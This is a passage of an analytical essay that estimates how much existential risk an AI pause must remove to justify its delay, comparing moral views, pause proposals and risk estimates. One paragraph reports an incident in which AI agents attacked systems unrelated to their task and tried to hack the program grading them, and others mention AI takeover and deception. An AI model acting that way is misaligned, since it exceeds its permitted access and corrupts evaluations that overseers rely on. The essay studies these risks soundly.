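| Greenblatt, if deaths are the only cost | 0.002 points | 500 years | 300 |
| Habryka, on what society would accept | 0.01 points | 100 years | 60 |
| Greenblatt, on common sense | About 0.1 points | 10 years | 6 |
| Barnett, on common sense | Nearer 1 point | About 1 year | About 1 |

(Greenblatt's own all-things-considered rate is missing because it mostly reflects other dangers.)

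### What spending and attitudes show

Barnett's evidence was mainly how people spend money. Individuals spend heavily on health care and societies fund a lot of medical research, while existential risk gets little money or political attention. Barnett also took government debt, low saving and falling birth rates as signs that people care little about later generations.

Greenblatt answered that the same reasoning would show that people hardly mind dying of old age, because research on ageing gets even less money than work on catastrophic risks and people pass up measures that would considerably lengthen their lives. Greenblatt instead inferred from spending that people care much more about children living full lives than about the old living longer. Greenblatt therefore started from the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25% a year, and halved it to allow for extra concern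 for children, which gives roughly 0.1 points.

Barnett replied that much of ordinary medicine treats ageing without calling it that. Campaigns against smoking, for instance, reduce damage that builds up with age. Barnett also predicted that people would pay high prices for an anti-ageing treatment that worked. Greenblatt partly accepted this, but still guessed that people, if asked, would give the deaths of children and younger adults five to ten times as much weight as the chance for others to live to 130.

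Such a weighting lowers the threshold even for someone who cares nothing about the far future, because most people who die during a pause are old. Suppose the old make up a tenth of the population and two-thirds of deaths, and their deaths count a fifth as much as younger people's. The threshold then falls from 0.61 points to about 0.3. It would fall to 0.1 only if people also had some further reason to want to avoid extinction.

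The spending evidence can't settle whether people mind extinction. Those who do may still neglect existential risk because they think it is remote, or because one person's contribution would change nothing. Greenblatt made a related point about governments, which don't yet take AGI seriously.

A critic of Bostrom's 2026 paper proposed a more direct test, which is to ask politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. Nobody now alive would die early, yet the critic was confident that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that governments still act more as if they were benefiting existing citizens than as if they counted all possible future people equally, and that their debts may even leave later generations worse off. Both points seem right. People probably do think extinction is worse than the deaths alone, but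 not by nearly as much as the impersonal view requires.

### Barnett's two five-year pauses

In a discussion of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, Barnett described two hypothetical five-year pauses. Barnett would oppose a pause that lowered existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider supporting one that lowered it by ten points and might even campaign for it. However, Barnett finds so large an effect implausible.

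If the existential risk is 20%, a five-year pause must remove 0.00000008 percentage points of it to make up for the lost galaxies, and about three percentage points to make up for the deaths. The first pause removes more than 12,000 times as much risk as the galaxies require, but only about 1/3,000 of what the deaths require. The second pause removes enough to make up for both.

The first pause also falls short of every rate in the table above. Even at Greenblatt's 0.002 points a year, a five-year delay would have to remove 0.01 points, ten times what this pause achieves. Opposing it so distinguishes Barnett only from people who apply the impersonal view without compromise. A five-year pause that removed one point would divide the participants better, since it would pass at 0.1 points a year but fail at the death rate.

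The size of the effect is also what Greenblatt and Barnett disagree about most. Greenblatt thinks a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve the risk, and has argued for a pause of only two years. That pause would begin once AI systems could do all safety-related work, and would stop only advances in general capability, so companies could keep finding uses for existing models. Barnett puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4%, and doubts that a pause would lower it by more than a tiny amount.

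A five-year pause that halved a 20% risk would remove ten percentage points, which is enough at any of the stated rates. Halving a 4% risk would remove two points, which is enough for Greenblatt but not for someone who counts only deaths, who would need 3.7. So Grace's claim that the dispute is about facts holds if the risk is high and a pause works well, but values decide the matter when a pause could remove only a point or two.

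### Weighting the views by expected value

We can also build a mixed rate from the moral views themselves. One method treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. We multiply an option's value under each view by our credence in that view (how likely we think it is to be correct), then add up the results. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, call this the expected moral value approach.

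The method needs a common unit because value might be on different scales in the two views. A natural choice is to count a living person's welfare equally in both. The impersonal view then differs only in also counting future people.

Let N be the number of people now alive, F the number of future lives at stake, and c the credence in the impersonal view. If λ₁ is the yearly death rate and λ₂ the fraction of the far future that a year's delay destroys, the combined loss rate is

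λ = (Nλ₁ + cFλ₂) / (N + cF)

Suppose that someone has only 1% credence in the impersonal view and expects a modest future of 100 trillion lives, spread over a million years on Earth. The future then gets the weight of one trillion lives, against 8.2 billion for the present. Each year of delay costs 63 million present lives and the equivalent of one million future ones, so

λ = 64 million / 1,008 billion = 0.0063%

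At a 20% risk, the threshold is 0.8 times the figure above, or 0.005 percentage points per year of delay. That is about 120 times lower than the threshold for deaths alone, even though it assumes 99% confidence that only existing people count. Removing one percentage point of risk would justify nearly 200 years of delay.

With a larger future, present lives barely affect the threshold. If 10³⁰ lives are possible, as Bostrom estimates for biological humans, a credence of one in a billion in the impersonal view gives practically the same threshold as that view alone.

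Greaves and Ord consider an action that makes present people slightly better off but adds a small risk of extinction. As the possible future population grows, the verdict under moral uncertainty comes to match that of the Total View, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. This happens however low one's credence in the Total View, provided it isn't zero, and even if most rival theories favour the action. Greaves and Ord show that the same result holds quite generally, and they think it at least very plausible that real future populations are large enough to produce it.

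Doubts about how long a safe outcome would last don't change the threshold much. In reply to a critic, Barnett argued that preventing an AI takeover now may only postpone the loss of human control, which would make prevention far less valuable. The critic answered that the stakes remain astronomical even with a 99% chance of eventually losing control. The critic is right under the expected-value method, because that chance cuts 10³⁰ lives to 10²⁸, which barely affects the threshold.

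Some people would reject the method because of these results, and Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with that reaction. Barnett objects that giving potential people significant weight makes everyone now alive negligible by comparison, and refuses to take seriously any moral framework with that result.

The stated rates don't seem to come from this method either. Greenblatt is mostly a longtermist, but a rate of 0.002 points gives future people the weight of only about 2.5 trillion lives. If 10³⁰ future lives were possible, that would imply a credence of less than one in a hundred million billion. Greenblatt said the rate was as high as 0.002 because it gave some weight to common-sense ethics, and that weight evidently did not disappear when the possible future population was very large.

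### Bargaining between the views

Another approach, which Bostrom and others suggested, imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make part of this idea precise by treating the theories as parties to a negotiation. They use a standard solution from bargaining theory, which picks the option with the highest value of

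(gain on view A)ᶜ × (gain on view B)¹⁻ᶜ

Here c is the credence in view A, and each gain is the improvement over the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties reach no deal. Multiplying all of one view's values by a million multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the choice doesn't change, and the size of the far future can't decide it alone.

In the earlier example, each year of a pause removes half as much risk as the year before. On the impersonal view, the best pause is then 28 years if the only loss from delay is galaxies. For someone who counts only the living, it is three years at today's death rate.

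Let each view's disagreement point be the other's favourite pause. The two methods then recommend these lengths, in whole years and with a possible future of 10³⁰ lives:

| Credence in the impersonal view | Expected value | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 years | 3 years |
| 1% | 28 years | 4 years |
| 10% | 28 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 28 years | 7 years |
| 90% | 28 years | 10 years |
| 100% | 28 years | 28 years |

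The seven-year bargain is easy to defend. On the impersonal view, extending the pause from three years to seven achieves 94% of the safety gained by extending it to 28, because research removes little risk after the seventh year. People alive today also keep 89% of what they would gain from a three-year pause instead of a 28-year one.

But the answer depends on the disagreement point, which the moral views don't determine. If failing to agree meant launching at once, the bargain at equal credences would be four years instead of seven. The method also gives an odd result when the only options are to accept or reject a single pause. If the views disagree, and each view's disagreement point is the option it likes less, the solution is a lottery. Someone with 10% credence in the view that favours the pause would adopt the pause with 10% probability.

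A government can divide money more easily than it can divide a yes-or-no decision. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes a version of bargaining in which each theory's representative receives a share of one's resources in proportion to one's credence in that theory. Someone with 10% credence in the impersonal view might therefore spend a tenth of a budget on that view's priorities, whatever they decide about a pause.

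Expected value can also give moderate answers if we drop the common unit and rescale the views so that each has the same amount at stake. If we rescale over all pauses from zero to 28 years, equal credence in each view makes a five-year pause best. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of the expected-value approach. In the version published in 2024, they leave the comparison open.

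A believer in the impersonal view can object to both compromises. On that view, saving 10³⁰ lives is more important than saving a trillion, and a method that ignores the difference leaves out the reason for caring so much about extinction. The objection is serious, but anyone who accepts it fully returns to the expected-value method, which gives a 28-year pause at 1% credence.

### Very small probabilities

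Maximizing expected value faces a related objection even if the impersonal view is certainly correct. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, a large enough reward means that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. Most people conclude that tiny probabilities of vast benefits shouldn't govern what they do.

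Barnett thinks some arguments for pausing AI have this structure. Barnett distinguishes arguments that a policy's tiny effect on existential risk outweighs everything else from arguments that the effect is moderate or large. Barnett rejects the first kind on ethical grounds, and considers the second kind ethically sound but often based on uncertain evidence.

Supporters of a pause mostly make the second kind. One person replied to Barnett that a five-year delay would lower existential risk by about ten percentage points, and another expected a reduction of at least 10% and probably much more. Greenblatt likewise said that nobody in the debate thinks a pause would make only a tiny difference.

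If they are right, the case for a pause hardly depends on the far future unless the reduction in risk is very small. A reduction of ten percentage points justifies a five-year delay even if we count only the deaths of people alive now. For a one-point reduction to justify it, extinction would have to be about three times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, which many people would accept without considering the far future. For a reduction of 0.001 points, it would have to be about 3,000 times as bad, and the argument then depends on very large numbers of future people.

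An expected reduction in existential risk of 0.1 percentage points might come from a policy that reliably removes 0.1 points, or from one with a 1% chance of removing ten. Someone who distrusts small probabilities has reason to prefer the first.

### Adding risk and declining to remove it

Habryka's evidence for a low rate was that governments wouldn't add 0.1 points of extinction risk to get AGI a year earlier. Greenblatt pointed out that we may not be able to infer from this what they would give up to remove the same risk, because people tend to favour whatever is already planned.

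Suppose a government could launch advanced AI in 2035 with a 20% risk of extinction, or in 2036 with a 19.9% risk. Ministers who had planned to launch in 2035 might refuse to wait a year for so small a reduction, but if they had planned on 2036, they might also refuse to add 0.1 percentage points of risk to launch a year earlier. The options are the same either way, so if only outcomes matter, one of the refusals is a mistake. Greenblatt also noted that governments already live with large nuclear risks that they could apparently reduce at some cost. Habryka's 0.01 points may therefore be too low for deciding whether to pause.

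Not every such asymmetry is a bias. A commenter on Grace's essay imagined injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with a drug that has a 10% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of extending her life to 200. The injection would raise her life expectancy, but almost any parent would be horrified, partly because nobody asked permission and partly because many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

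This second distinction helps the case for a pause only if we know which choice counts as causing harm. One of Barnett's critics argued that people can sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. Barnett replied that a legal pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head, because it forcibly stops people who are trying to help. Barnett also favours a general presumption of liberty over one of caution. Someone whose default is unregulated development will see the pause as the harmful act, while someone whose default is a world without superintelligence will see launching one as the harmful act.

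Attachment to the present world may also limit acceptable risk in a way that a yearly rate can't express. Greenblatt guessed that, on a common-sense view concerned only with people now alive, AI should be postponed indefinitely if it were expected to kill more than a certain share of them, somewhere between 5% and 20%, even if the delay did nothing to make AI safer. In Bostrom's simplest model, which also counts only people now alive, launching is worthwhile at any risk up to 97%.

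## What actual pause proposals would have to achieve

Supporters of an AI pause rarely say how many percentage points of existential risk it would remove. But anyone can work out from the length of a proposed pause how much risk it would have to remove to be worth the delay, and then ask whether that much is plausible. The main proposals range from a six-week delay at one company to a worldwide treaty with no end date.

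### Four proposals and their terms

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. It asked all AI developers to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. No leading developer paused, and the letter doesn't estimate how much risk a pause would remove.

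Anthropic's delay for better security and alignment runs from November 2026 to January 2027 and covers only the pretraining of its next model. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident prompted the delay, and that six weeks is very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary. Amodei doesn't say how much risk the delay removes. According to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, he has repeatedly put the overall chance of disaster at around 15% to 25%, which would put the running example's 20% close to his view.

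The five-year slowdown that Greenblatt thinks could halve the risk would remove ten percentage points in the running example. Greenblatt's two-year version applies only if AI is advancing very fast, and aims to leave at least two and a half years between the first AI that can automate AI research and AI that far exceeds human ability. If normal progress would leave that much time, Greenblatt sees no need for a slowdown. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 30% and expects the two-year version to remove a third to a half of it.

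Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no time limit, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. They suggest that a team of people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence could guide the transition. Since they regard superintelligence built any time soon as almost certain doom, they would expect the treaty to remove nearly all of a risk close to 100%.

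Other open-ended proposals include a condition for ending the pause. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, with over 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. We can't tell from either condition how many years the world would wait.

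### What each proposal would have to remove

The table shows how much each proposal must reduce existential risk to be worth the delay, assuming the risk without a pause is 20%. Each of the last three columns includes only one type of loss from delay. The treaty has no fixed length, so the table includes results for 20 and 50 years.

| Proposal | Delay | Cut its supporters expect | Needed if only galaxies are lost | Needed at a background risk of 0.1% a year | Needed if only deaths count |
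|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | 6 months | No figure | 0.000000008 points | 0.04 points | 0.3 points |
| Anthropic, official length | 6 weeks | No figure | 0.000000002 points | 0.009 points | 0.07 points |
| Anthropic, modelled effect | 3 days | No figure | 0.0000000001 points | 0.0007 points | 0.005 points |
| Slowdown | 5 years | 10 points | 0.00000008 points | 0.4 points | 3.2 points |
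| Treaty | 20 years | Nearly the whole risk | 0.0000003 points | 1.6 points | 18 points |
| Treaty | 50 years | Nearly the whole risk | 0.0000008 points | 4.1 points | More than the whole risk |

Greenblatt expects the five-year slowdown to remove ten percentage points of risk, three times what the most demanding of these tests requires. Someone who counts only deaths could support the slowdown even if they gave it only a one-in-three chance of working that well and expected no effect otherwise. It would then remove 3.3 points on average, which is just enough.

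The treaty is much harder to defend if only people now alive count. About a fifth of them will die in the next 22 years, so if the existential risk from AI is 20%, more of them would die during a treaty lasting longer than that than it could save, even if it made AI perfectly safe. On the impersonal view, which also counts future people, a 50-year treaty has to remove only about four percentage points of AI risk to make up for other catastrophes that might happen in the meantime.

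But Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is much higher than 20%. If it were 95%, a 20-year treaty would have to remove only about one percentage point of risk to be worthwhile, even counting only deaths, because so few people could expect to benefit from launching early. The dispute over their treaty is therefore much more about how dangerous AI is than about how to value the people who would die while waiting.

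### How long a pause really delays AI

The Anthropic delay has two rows in the table because the company's research continues in the meantime, and Lifland's median estimate of the real delay was only two to three days. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, warns that delaying training creates an "algorithmic overhang". Researchers keep finding better methods while training is on hold, so the eventual model is better than one trained six weeks earlier would have been, which makes up for most of the lost time.

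Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day waiting period after it trains each model that advances the frontier, which may delay AI by more than the six-week training delay. During the wait, its researchers will not be allowed to use the new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, about 12 times as long as the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The wait recurs with every new model and each time slows the research that leads to the next one. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

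These results all come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm one another, and Lifland stresses that the estimates for waiting periods are very uncertain. Amodei also wants legislation that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock say that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months in the same model.

About 170,000 people die every day, so about 510,000 people, or 0.006% of the world's population, would die during a three-day delay. At a 20% existential risk, the pause must remove 0.8 times that share, or 0.005 percentage points of risk, to be worth the delay. About 7.1 million people would die during a six-week delay, which raises the threshold to 0.07 points. The higher threshold applies if new medicines arrive six weeks late, and the lower one if the benefits are delayed only as long as the dangers are. New medicines might not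 be delayed at all, because Anthropic's competitors are still training models that could speed up the same research.

Either way, Anthropic wouldn't have to reduce the risk by much. Suppose its models account for a quarter of the total risk, or five percentage points. The delay would be worthwhile if it made them 0.1% less likely to cause a catastrophe, or 1.4% less likely if the benefits really do arrive six weeks late.

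If safety depends on how much time passes before dangerous AI arrives, a short effective delay also limits what the pause can achieve. Three extra days then allow three more days of safety research, so the pause is worth the delay exactly when a longer one would be. Amodei, however, wants a pause so that the next model meets a higher standard before its training begins. For that purpose, Anthropic gets six weeks of work on security and alignment while postponing powerful AI by only a few days, which is an unusually good trade if the work succeeds.

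One commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the pause is real, asking if Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause causes almost no delay and adds almost no safety. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception, and a third pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could lower the risk even if the training delay does not.

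Other critics think the measures are real but far too small. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says the 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models will follow once AI starts improving itself, which would bring the total wait to 12 weeks.

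These critics could be right even though a pause has to remove so little risk to be worth the delay, because a pause that is better than none may still be too short. If another month of work would remove more than 0.05 percentage points of risk, someone who counts only deaths should want that month too. Someone who counts the far future should want it even if it would remove much less.

### How much risk a year of pause removes

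Amodei claims that a year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk, but gives no number. Several people have given numbers, but they start from very different levels of risk. To compare them, the next table converts each one into the average share of the starting risk removed per year, and applies that share to a 20% risk. It includes an online pause advocate's assumption that waiting from 2034 until 2100 would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 70%.

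| Estimate | Situation | Starting risk | Share removed per year | Cut per year from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | 12-month pause once AI automates software engineering | 75% | 47% | 9.3 points |
| Bostrom | First 1.3 years after developers have the system | 20% | 37% | 7.3 points |
| Greenblatt | Two-year pause once AI can do all safety work | 30% | 17–25% | 3.3–5 points |
| Open Philanthropy | 20 years of research | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5 points |
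| *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* | Each year of research after 2022 | 50% | 2% | 0.4 points |
| Advocate of waiting until 2100 | 66 years of research | 50% | 0.6% | 0.1 points |

These figures come from illustrations and assumptions, not measurements. Open Philanthropy and the advocate chose theirs to illustrate a calculation, Bostrom's comes from one of several invented scenarios, and Gan's depends on an assumption about how productive safety research is. Barnett, who thinks a pause would hardly lower the risk, would put the figure lower than any in the table.

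The three highest estimates assume a pause late in development, when researchers can study very advanced systems and use them in the work. The three lowest describe ordinary research over many years. If only deaths count, a year's delay has to remove 0.61 percentage points of existential risk, so only the three late pauses are worthwhile. If only the far future counts and the background risk is 0.1% a year, all six are worthwhile, though the last only narrowly.

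The advocate of waiting until 2100 reached a more confident conclusion by including the value of a vast future and assuming that 66 years of delay would reduce that value by only 1%. On those assumptions, if the risk is 50%, the wait has to lower it by half a percentage point, and it lowers it by 20. The plan would be terrible for people alive today, because most of them would die before 2100.

Greenblatt gives the most explicit reasons for a high figure. If progress is very fast, people might have only a few months between fully automating AI research and having to hand safety work over to AI systems. Perhaps 7% of the effort in those months would go to alignment. A two-year pause would make this period about ten times as long, and developers could raise alignment's share to 70%, so the total work on alignment would grow a hundredfold.

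A hundredfold increase in alignment work is between six and seven doublings. To halve the risk, each doubling would have to remove about 10% of the risk that remained. To justify the two years of delay to someone who counts only deaths, each doubling would have to remove only about 1%, which seems a modest requirement. The hundredfold figure leaves out alignment work from earlier years. If that work carries over to the final systems, the pause increases the total by a smaller factor, so there are fewer doublings and each would have to remove more of the risk.

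Barnett questions whether the extra work would be productive. In Barnett's view, safety research depends on feedback from building and using new systems, and a pause would interrupt that feedback. Greenblatt answers that very fast progress would interrupt it too, because AI would change faster than anyone could learn from experience with it. Greenblatt's pause would also let companies keep putting existing models to new uses, so some of the feedback would continue. This reply works if AI would otherwise go from expert level to far beyond it within a year, as Greenblatt expects, but it is much weaker if that change would take a decade.

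Some evidence suggests that researchers would have something useful to study during a pause. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program grading them. He says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Researchers can now study such misbehaviour directly, whereas a few years ago they could only theorise about it. But we can't tell from these incidents how quickly research would fix the problem, or whether a fix for today's agents would work on much more capable ones.

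### Pausing early or late

Amodei says the 2023 letter came too early for developers to make good use of the extra time. He says the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to solve alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are an almost endless source of insight. If he is right, a six-month pause in 2023 would have achieved less than a six-month pause now. At the rates for ordinary research, 0.4 or 0.5 percentage points a year, it would have cut a 20% risk by 0.2 to 0.25 points. That is less than the 0.3 points needed to make up for the deaths but several times the 0.04 needed to make up for background risk.

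Besides time for experiments on GPT-4, the letter's signatories asked for new regulators, a system for tracking large pools of computing power, liability rules and more public money for safety research. The objection about bacteria doesn't apply to these requests, because governments could have begun work on all of them without more capable models. That work might also have made a later pause easier to organise.

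Bostrom, who also favours a late pause, adds that an early one may use up the public's patience. Suppose a government could get support for only one year-long pause. In the running example, an early pause might remove 0.4 points of risk and a well-timed late pause 5. Waiting is then better if the government has more than an 8% chance of timing the late pause well.

Pausing at the right moment may be hard. Greenblatt thinks AI could go from matching human experts to far surpassing them in less than a year, and perhaps in less than four months, which would leave little time to recognize that moment and act. An international agreement also takes time to negotiate. Lifland wants a pause now partly to show China that the United States is serious before the two countries negotiate a longer slowdown.

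People also disagree about how close AI is to becoming dangerous. Mowshowitz reports Christiano's prediction that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. If so, the late pause that Bostrom recommends would have to start almost immediately, so pausing now would mean pausing at the most productive time. Someone who expects another decade of gradual progress should still prefer to wait.

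### How a pause could raise the risk

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, and several of them would make AI itself more dangerous. He calls them "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

The most familiar worry is that careful developers will pause while careless ones continue. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if a careful developer builds it quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. On those numbers, a pause that lowered the careful developer's risk from 20% to 19% would be a mistake if it had more than about a 5% chance of handing the lead to the rival. This is a strong argument against a long pause by one company, but a weaker one against a six-week delay, which is unlikely to change who leads.

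Competitors might also slow down when the leader does. Amodei concedes that a company at the front speeds up the whole field, and Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to lead the way on safety also pushes others to race. If so, a pause by the leader removes some of the pressure on everyone else to race. Bostrom also finds a pause by a front-runner relatively attractive, partly because it needs no new regulator. But he sees little room for one now, because it's unclear who is ahead and any lead is only a few months.

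American developers could pause for longer together than one could alone. Amodei says they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a pause that covered all of them could last roughly that long before China caught up. China would catch up before a five-year slowdown ended. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland instead argues that because the lead is so short and a safe slowdown takes many years, the slowdown requires an agreement with China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing the race.

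An agreement to pause creates dangers of its own. Each country might suspect the others of cheating and start a secret programme in response. Countries that refused to sign would keep developing AI, and Bostrom expects those to be the least cooperative ones. Even under the short US–Chinese suspension he suggests, inspectors could find algorithm research much harder to detect than large training runs.

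National governments might also exempt their armed forces. Development would then move from companies to military programmes, where Bostrom expects more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent work on alignment. A small group could also find it easier to seize power with AI's help. A domestic moratorium with a security exemption might therefore be worse than no moratorium. An international ban on all new frontier systems might avoid these problems if it covered military projects and countries could verify compliance.

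If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, developers could also make a dangerous sudden leap when it ended. The overhang that shrinks Anthropic's six weeks to a few days is a small example. A larger overhang would lower the threshold, because the benefits of AI would be delayed less, but it would also raise the risk. Bostrom notes that society would have had no chance to adapt to the intermediate models. In an extreme case, a pause might last until people could run dangerous AI on ordinary consumer hardware, and no government could then control it.

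Supporters designed their proposals with this problem in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares would ban the computing infrastructure and algorithm research as well as the AI itself. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would slow the discovery of new methods during the pause. annawang would make companies wait before using a new model internally but let them continue training, so that no backlog builds up.

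The stricter of these measures require a lot of control. Bostrom worries that the machinery for enforcing a pause could push the future in a totalitarian direction, and Barnett fears a much less free and dynamic world. Greenblatt expects a slowdown of a year or two to have the opposite effect, because it would give society time to respond. If AI advances very fast, a handful of people may gain enormous power before anyone else can. All three could be right about different proposals, since a two-year slowdown needs far less enforcement than a permanent ban on algorithm research.

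Finally, advocates of a pause can lose credibility. People may decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one, or the public may ignore a warning, see no catastrophe and stop listening. Roughly the second happened in 2023, when developers ignored the letter and no disaster followed. Yet the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement has about four times as many signatures as that letter, and the head of a leading developer now argues for slowing down. Signatures are weak evidence of influence, but the letter's failure doesn't seem to have discredited the cause. Bostrom also mentions that an unsuccessful campaign may lead governments to fund more safety research as a compromise.

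### A pause that might backfire

Suppose that a pause has a 60% chance of lowering the risk from 20% to 15% and a 40% chance of raising it to 25%. The expected reduction is

0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 percentage point

Whether a one-point reduction is enough depends on how long the pause lasts and how much harm the delay does. The table gives the reduction each view requires, and the minimum chance of success for a pause with these two possible results to be worth the delay.

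| What delay costs | Cut needed for one year | Chance of success needed | Cut needed for five years | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxies | 0.000000016 points | Just over 50% | 0.00000008 points | Just over 50% |
| Background risk of 0.1% a year | 0.08 points | 51% | 0.4 points | 54% |
| Deaths at today's rate | 0.61 points | 56% | 3.2 points | 82% |
| Deaths in Bostrom's basic model | 2 points | 70% | 10 points | Impossible |

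With a 60% chance of success, a one-year pause is worthwhile on every view except Bostrom's basic model, which exaggerates how many people die in the next few years. A five-year pause is still worthwhile for someone who cares about the far future and worries about other catastrophes. It is also worthwhile at Greenblatt's overall rate of 0.1 points a year. It is clearly not worthwhile for someone who counts only deaths.

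Even with no danger of a backfire, the five-year pause would fall slightly short of being worth the delay for that person. A 60% chance of removing five points of risk, with no effect otherwise, removes three points on average, and the pause has to remove 3.2. It would also need a higher chance of success or a reduction of more than five points when it works.

A government could also end a failing pause early. Suppose that after one year it can tell whether the pause is working, perhaps because inspectors have found secret projects or a careless rival has taken the lead. If it stops at that point, the risk has risen by only one point instead of five. The expected reduction is then

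0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.6 percentage points

The average delay also falls from five years to 3.4, and a delay of that length must reduce existential risk by about 2.1 percentage points to be worth it. The pause would then be worthwhile even for someone who counts only the deaths of people alive today, although its chance of success is still 60%.
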